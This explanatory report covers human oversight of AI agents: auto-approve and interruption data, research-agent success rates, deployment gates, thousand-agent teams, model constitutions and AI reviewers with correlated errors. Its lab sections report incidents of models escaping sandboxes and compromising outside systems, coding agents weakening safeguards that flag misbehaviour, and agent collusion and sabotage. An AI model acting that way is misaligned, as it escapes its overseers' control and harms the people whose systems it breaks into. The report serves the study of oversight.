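A much larger study at Microsoft suggests that these reactions extend beyond Team Agent. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 employees and surveyed 1,534 more for *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* About half of the survey respondents rated the qualities of a good human co-worker, and the rest rated the same qualities in an AI.

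Respondents wanted AI to disagree with them and to show its sources and uncertainty, and they wanted this more strongly from AI than from people. One wrote, "I don't need a lap dog or yes man!" They were divided over whether AI should take the initiative, manage conflicts or be warm. One complained of having to do "damage control" after an AI acted too soon. In 59% of their explanations for giving low priority to AI taking ownership and similar qualities, respondents said that accountability had to stay with people.

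The survey records preferences about AI tools in general, few of which would have been part of a group the way Team Agent was. Only about 8% of the employees invited gave a usable response, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Still, the survey respondents and the Google interviewees were strikingly similar in welcoming criticism of their work but disputing the AI's right to act on it.

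The designers and developers whom Vishwarupe and colleagues interviewed tried to settle such questions before deployment. They narrowed what a model could do or added reviews until a person was clearly in charge. If that failed, they often dropped the project, even when they expected the model to be useful. Team Agent's users had to work out its role after it joined their teams. Each team had an administrator to set the agent's access, but Qadri and colleagues recommend that companies also establish who is responsible for what an agent does. One Microsoft interviewee said the worst outcome would be an AI making the interviewee's decisions and leaving them "responsible" for cleaning up.

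## Coding and research agents inside AI companies

Companies that build AI agents were among the first to give them large amounts of work. *When AI builds itself* describes how staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at first wrote all their own code, began copying short snippets from chatbots in 2023, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files. A programmer who pastes in a snippet has at least seen it, but an agent can change forty files while she is away, so she has to decide which of them to look at and whether to do so before or after the change.

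### From approving to interrupting

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user for approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says this prevents users from starting a large task and walking away. Users can turn off the requests with a setting known as full auto-approve.

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them chose full auto-approve about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, they chose it more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Users with around ten sessions did so in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

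If an agent is about to rewrite a settings file that nobody wanted changed, a new user can refuse the agent's request for approval and has nothing to interrupt. An experienced user who has turned those requests off has to notice the change on the screen and stop the agent. Anthropic explains the pattern this way, and adds that experienced users may have a better sense of when to step in.

The change of setting is probably not the whole explanation. For it to account for the rise by itself, users would have to interrupt roughly 1% of turns when approving each action and 21% when approving none:

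0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

A gap that wide is possible, but it seems more likely that something else changed too. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Many interruptions have little to do with oversight. In a sample of 500,000, 32% of interruptions were to correct Claude or supply missing technical context, 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because users already had the help they needed. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform the agent in about three turns out of a hundred, and nobody knows how many of the other 97 needed correcting.

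Anthropic concludes that experienced users have not necessarily given up oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are less hopeful in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They agree that constant requests for approval wear people out until they stop reading what they approve. But they think watching the agent is also likely to fail, because agents produce plans, commands and text faster than anyone can follow, and people who no longer do the work lose the skill to judge it. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will do what its plan says. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues rely on comes from other kinds of automation or from chatbots, so it does not show how fast a programmer's judgment fades. Anthropic's data can't settle the disagreement either, because they show how often users stepped in but not how often they should have.

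Claude Code also stops itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These pauses help when the agent has noticed that it is unsure, but they don't catch mistakes it makes confidently. A supervising physician who waits for a nurse practitioner's questions has the same problem.

Anthropic recommends that regulators not require a person to approve every action an agent takes. The company sells agents and would benefit from such a policy, but the recommendation is reasonable for software, since programmers can test code and undo most changes before release. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, Claude itself classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as emailing a customer, though that is still about 8,000 actions. A firm could require approval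 only for irreversible actions and leave most of the work uninterrupted.

### An intern with an uneven record

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had one. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines a "research intern" as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

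The definition leaves out how often the intern has to succeed. OpenAI published estimates of success rates in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Work that researchers gave to agents | Period in 2026 | Completed without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | March | 23% |
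| Tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | October | 46% |
| Tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
| Tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

The agents improved a great deal in seven months, though OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed what they delegated. The last two rows make it harder to give the agents a single title. Out of ten tasks of each kind, a researcher can expect about eight monitoring tasks to succeed without help but only two or three coding tasks, so the 52% average doesn't describe either kind of work.

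A success rate alone doesn't show where an agent needs the closest supervision. Coding errors often become obvious when someone runs the code. If an agent watching a training run misses a problem, the researcher sees nothing unusual and may assume the run is going well. The 21% of monitoring tasks that agents did not complete unaided could therefore do more harm than many of the coding failures, depending on how the agents failed.

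OpenAI's claim about tasks lasting several days applies only to work done "under human direction". Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September announcement involved at least one human intervention. People also set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from August 2026, reports that research without a well-defined task was still challenging for agents. The researchers call that finding tentative and acknowledge that their known views on self-improving AI could have influenced the work. The finding is compatible with OpenAI's announcement, because OpenAI's definition of an intern requires only the ability to do well-defined tasks.

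The term "intern" usefully conveys that somebody else chooses the work and answers for it, but it is a poor guide to how much checking the work needs. Supervisors would do better to decide that task by task, as medical educators do.

The amount of work an agent does matters as much to oversight as its title. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agent work for each eight-hour day. eWeek points out that this measures the work handed over, not the number of researchers agents could replace. At that rate, a researcher who spent an hour a day checking would have less than two and a half minutes for each hour of agent work.

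Researchers also turn to one another less. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues fix broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The agents evidently save time, but a colleague who helps fix an experiment may also ask whether it is worth running, and researchers may now have fewer of those conversations.

### Gates between research, staff use and release

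Besides supervising individual tasks, OpenAI decides where a new model may be used. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, distinguishes research, internal deployment to staff, and external deployment to the public. A model must pass a review before moving from one stage to the next.

During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (closed computing environments) with no live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is quick for a large computing system, but a typical turn in Claude Code takes 45 seconds, so an agent could do a good deal before it stops.

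OpenAI tests the alignment of models it uses internally (whether they behave as their developers intend) and monitors them closely. It adds protections against misuse by the public when it releases a model.

OpenAI tightened these controls after some of its models escaped a test environment in July. According to the company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models circumvented their isolation during internal security tests and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. In September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

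The gates apply prior review to the promotion instead of to each action. They have two limits. A model passes or fails as a whole, although its ability varies by task, so clearing it for staff use does not show that it can write serving code. And OpenAI, which wants to use the model, also decides whether it is ready. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run (a kind of training that rewards a model for good results). Ideally the documents would be *safety cases*, the structured arguments from evidence used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it is working towards this.

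Staff use of a model before its public release is in some ways riskier than the release itself, because agents inside the company can work on the systems that train and monitor AI, which an agent handling a customer's invoices cannot access. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

Restricting one model can also move work to others. In August, OpenAI limited its Astra model to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while computing power for other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. This is a good result if the other models are less dangerous, but it also means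 that restricting one model may do little to slow research overall.

Outsiders have begun trying to hold OpenAI responsible for its agents. EconoTimes reported on 18 November that California had sued the company, alleging at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments. The state wants a court to order safeguards.

### A thousand agents and one lead

Anthropic has gone furthest in describing how agents can direct one another. In September 2026 it published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher's direction. Such a proof spells out every step in a programming language, in this case Lean, so that software can confirm that each step follows.

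*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a second attempt with 1,000 agents and no researcher steering them. Anthropic made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. It told the lead to divide the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to check with the lead when a task was unclear. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a database. They finished in 28.7 hours, and their proof was a seventh as long as the first attempt's.

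Anthropic started the second team with 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements used, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results already proved in the September run. Martin and colleagues call the work a toy experiment, but nobody could have approved each action. If all the agents worked throughout, they put in about 28,700 hours, or some 14 years of a person's working days.

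Software supervised the agents. A classifier, an AI system that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious, checked every command and file edit before it took effect. A separate monitor reviewed every action afterwards, and each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access. On paper, this is stricter than the supervision of almost any human employee, because it combines checks beforehand with a review of every action afterwards. In practice, its strictness depends on what the classifier and the monitor can recognise.

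The hierarchy also avoids some of the confusion that arises among agents with no clear ranking. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. Agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but do worse as long-lived peers with no clear ranking. However, a single lead's mistakes can reach 999 helpers, and Martin and colleagues mention no way for a helper to raise a concern with anyone above the lead. Lean limits the harm in mathematics because it rejects a false step no matter who ordered it, but a team of agents running a company's finances would have no such checker.

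### How agents may object

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on how a model should disagree with the people it works for.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to object to instructions from anyone, including Anthropic, and to refuse work it judges seriously unethical. It must do so openly. Claude may not lie, sabotage the work, secretly do it badly, or resist people who want to stop or retrain it. If Anthropic tells it through official channels to stop, it should stop, though it can say it disagrees. Anthropic argues that people must be able to correct Claude because a current model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without being aware of them.

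The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who built the product, then the user's. The model should speak up when a request seems mistaken or against the user's interests, but leave the decision to the user. Before it acts independently, it needs an agreed scope that covers which intermediate goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. It may not try to evade shutdown or make itself an enforcer of law or morality.

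Under both sets of rules, an agent can refuse an order but cannot carry out its own alternative, like a nurse practitioner in a restricted state. The agent has no equivalent of the cockpit's two-challenge rule, which lets a first officer take the controls. This caution makes sense while developers cannot reliably tell a model with good judgment from one that only appears to have it. But a sound objection achieves nothing unless a person reads it, and in a session with full auto-approve, the user may find it only after the agent has finished.

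*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during Anthropic's own security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models continued despite signs that the targets were real. Anthropic concluded that they had discounted this evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

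The people who set up the tests share the blame, since they gave the models false information. But Anthropic had foreseen this kind of error. In the constitution, it asks Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, and to consider what its actions would do if the situation were real. Before flight 173 ran out of fuel, United Airlines likewise had a written rule that crew members must speak up. The models in the security tests were allowed to stop and ask, and were told to be cautious, but neither helped once they had explained away the evidence that something was wrong.

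### When another model does the checking

As agents produce more than people can read, companies increasingly use AI to review AI. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each action for danger before the agent carries it out. Anthropic offers this mode as a compromise between constant permission requests and none. Willison thinks it is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

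Review by a second agent is less effective when that agent tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 changes, 100 of them faulty. If the reviewing agent misses one in ten of the faulty changes, it approves 10. If it shares many of the first agent's blind spots and misses six in ten, it approves 60.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that they share errors. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models shared many even when different companies had built them.

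Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Both groups tested models that are now old, largely on questions with fixed answers, so the exact figures may not hold for current agents reviewing code.

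People also share errors. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Still, a human reviewer has a different history from a model, and two human reviewers differ more than two copies of Claude do. Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes a request that it act as a check on other agents, including its own copies, and not go along with them if they drift towards something harmful. Copies are the hardest for Claude to check, because whatever misled one is likely to mislead another.

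Using another company's model as the reviewer should help somewhat, though less than it appears to if the best models make the same mistakes. A different kind of check is probably more useful. Lean checks proofs by applying fixed rules, so it does not reproduce a model's misconceptions. Tests can provide a similar check on a program, but only if they are independent of the agent that wrote the code. An agent that has misunderstood a task can build the same misunderstanding into the code and its tests, and Mitchell and colleagues report that developers often assume code is correct once it passes its tests.

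The difficulty also affects how companies measure agents. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which research tasks had succeeded. If that classifier tends to accept the kinds of wrong answers the agents give, the success rates are too high.

### Who signs a proof

When people who use agents talk about human control, they can mean controlling what an agent does or deciding who answers for what it writes, which are separate problems. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compares two Reddit communities in their first week of activity. In the one about running agents, people discussed permissions, limits and ways to undo mistakes. In the one about a social network for agents, they were more concerned with whose words the posts were and who was responsible for them. The study covers 698 threads, and a single analyst sorted the topics,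 so it is only a rough guide.

Mathematicians now have to decide who is responsible for each paper that AI helps write. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclose AI contributions. Anthropic lists Claude as the author of its papers, while OpenAI lists itself. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans.

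The mathematician Doron Zeilberger has for decades listed his computer, under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, as a co-author, and readers understood that Zeilberger would answer for the paper. If Claude is a paper's only author, nobody answers for it unless Anthropic accepts that responsibility.

In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors decided that chatbots cannot be authors, because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. By that standard, OpenAI's practice is better than Anthropic's, because a company can correct a paper, withdraw it and face the consequences of publishing it. But the company may have no employee who understands the argument well enough to answer questions about it, and its name doesn't identify who chose the problem and checked the result.

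Anthropic's practice has the advantage of honesty. If Claude found the proof, a human name at the top would mislead readers about where the idea came from, and a mathematician could build a career on work she did not do. Journals could preserve both honesty and accountability by separately recording who or what produced the argument and which person is responsible for it.

Computer checking makes the dispute less urgent but does not end it. Lean can check every step of a proof, so readers need not trust the author on those steps, but it cannot confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means or that the definitions match theirs. A reader who finds a subtle error in a definition needs a person to contact about it.
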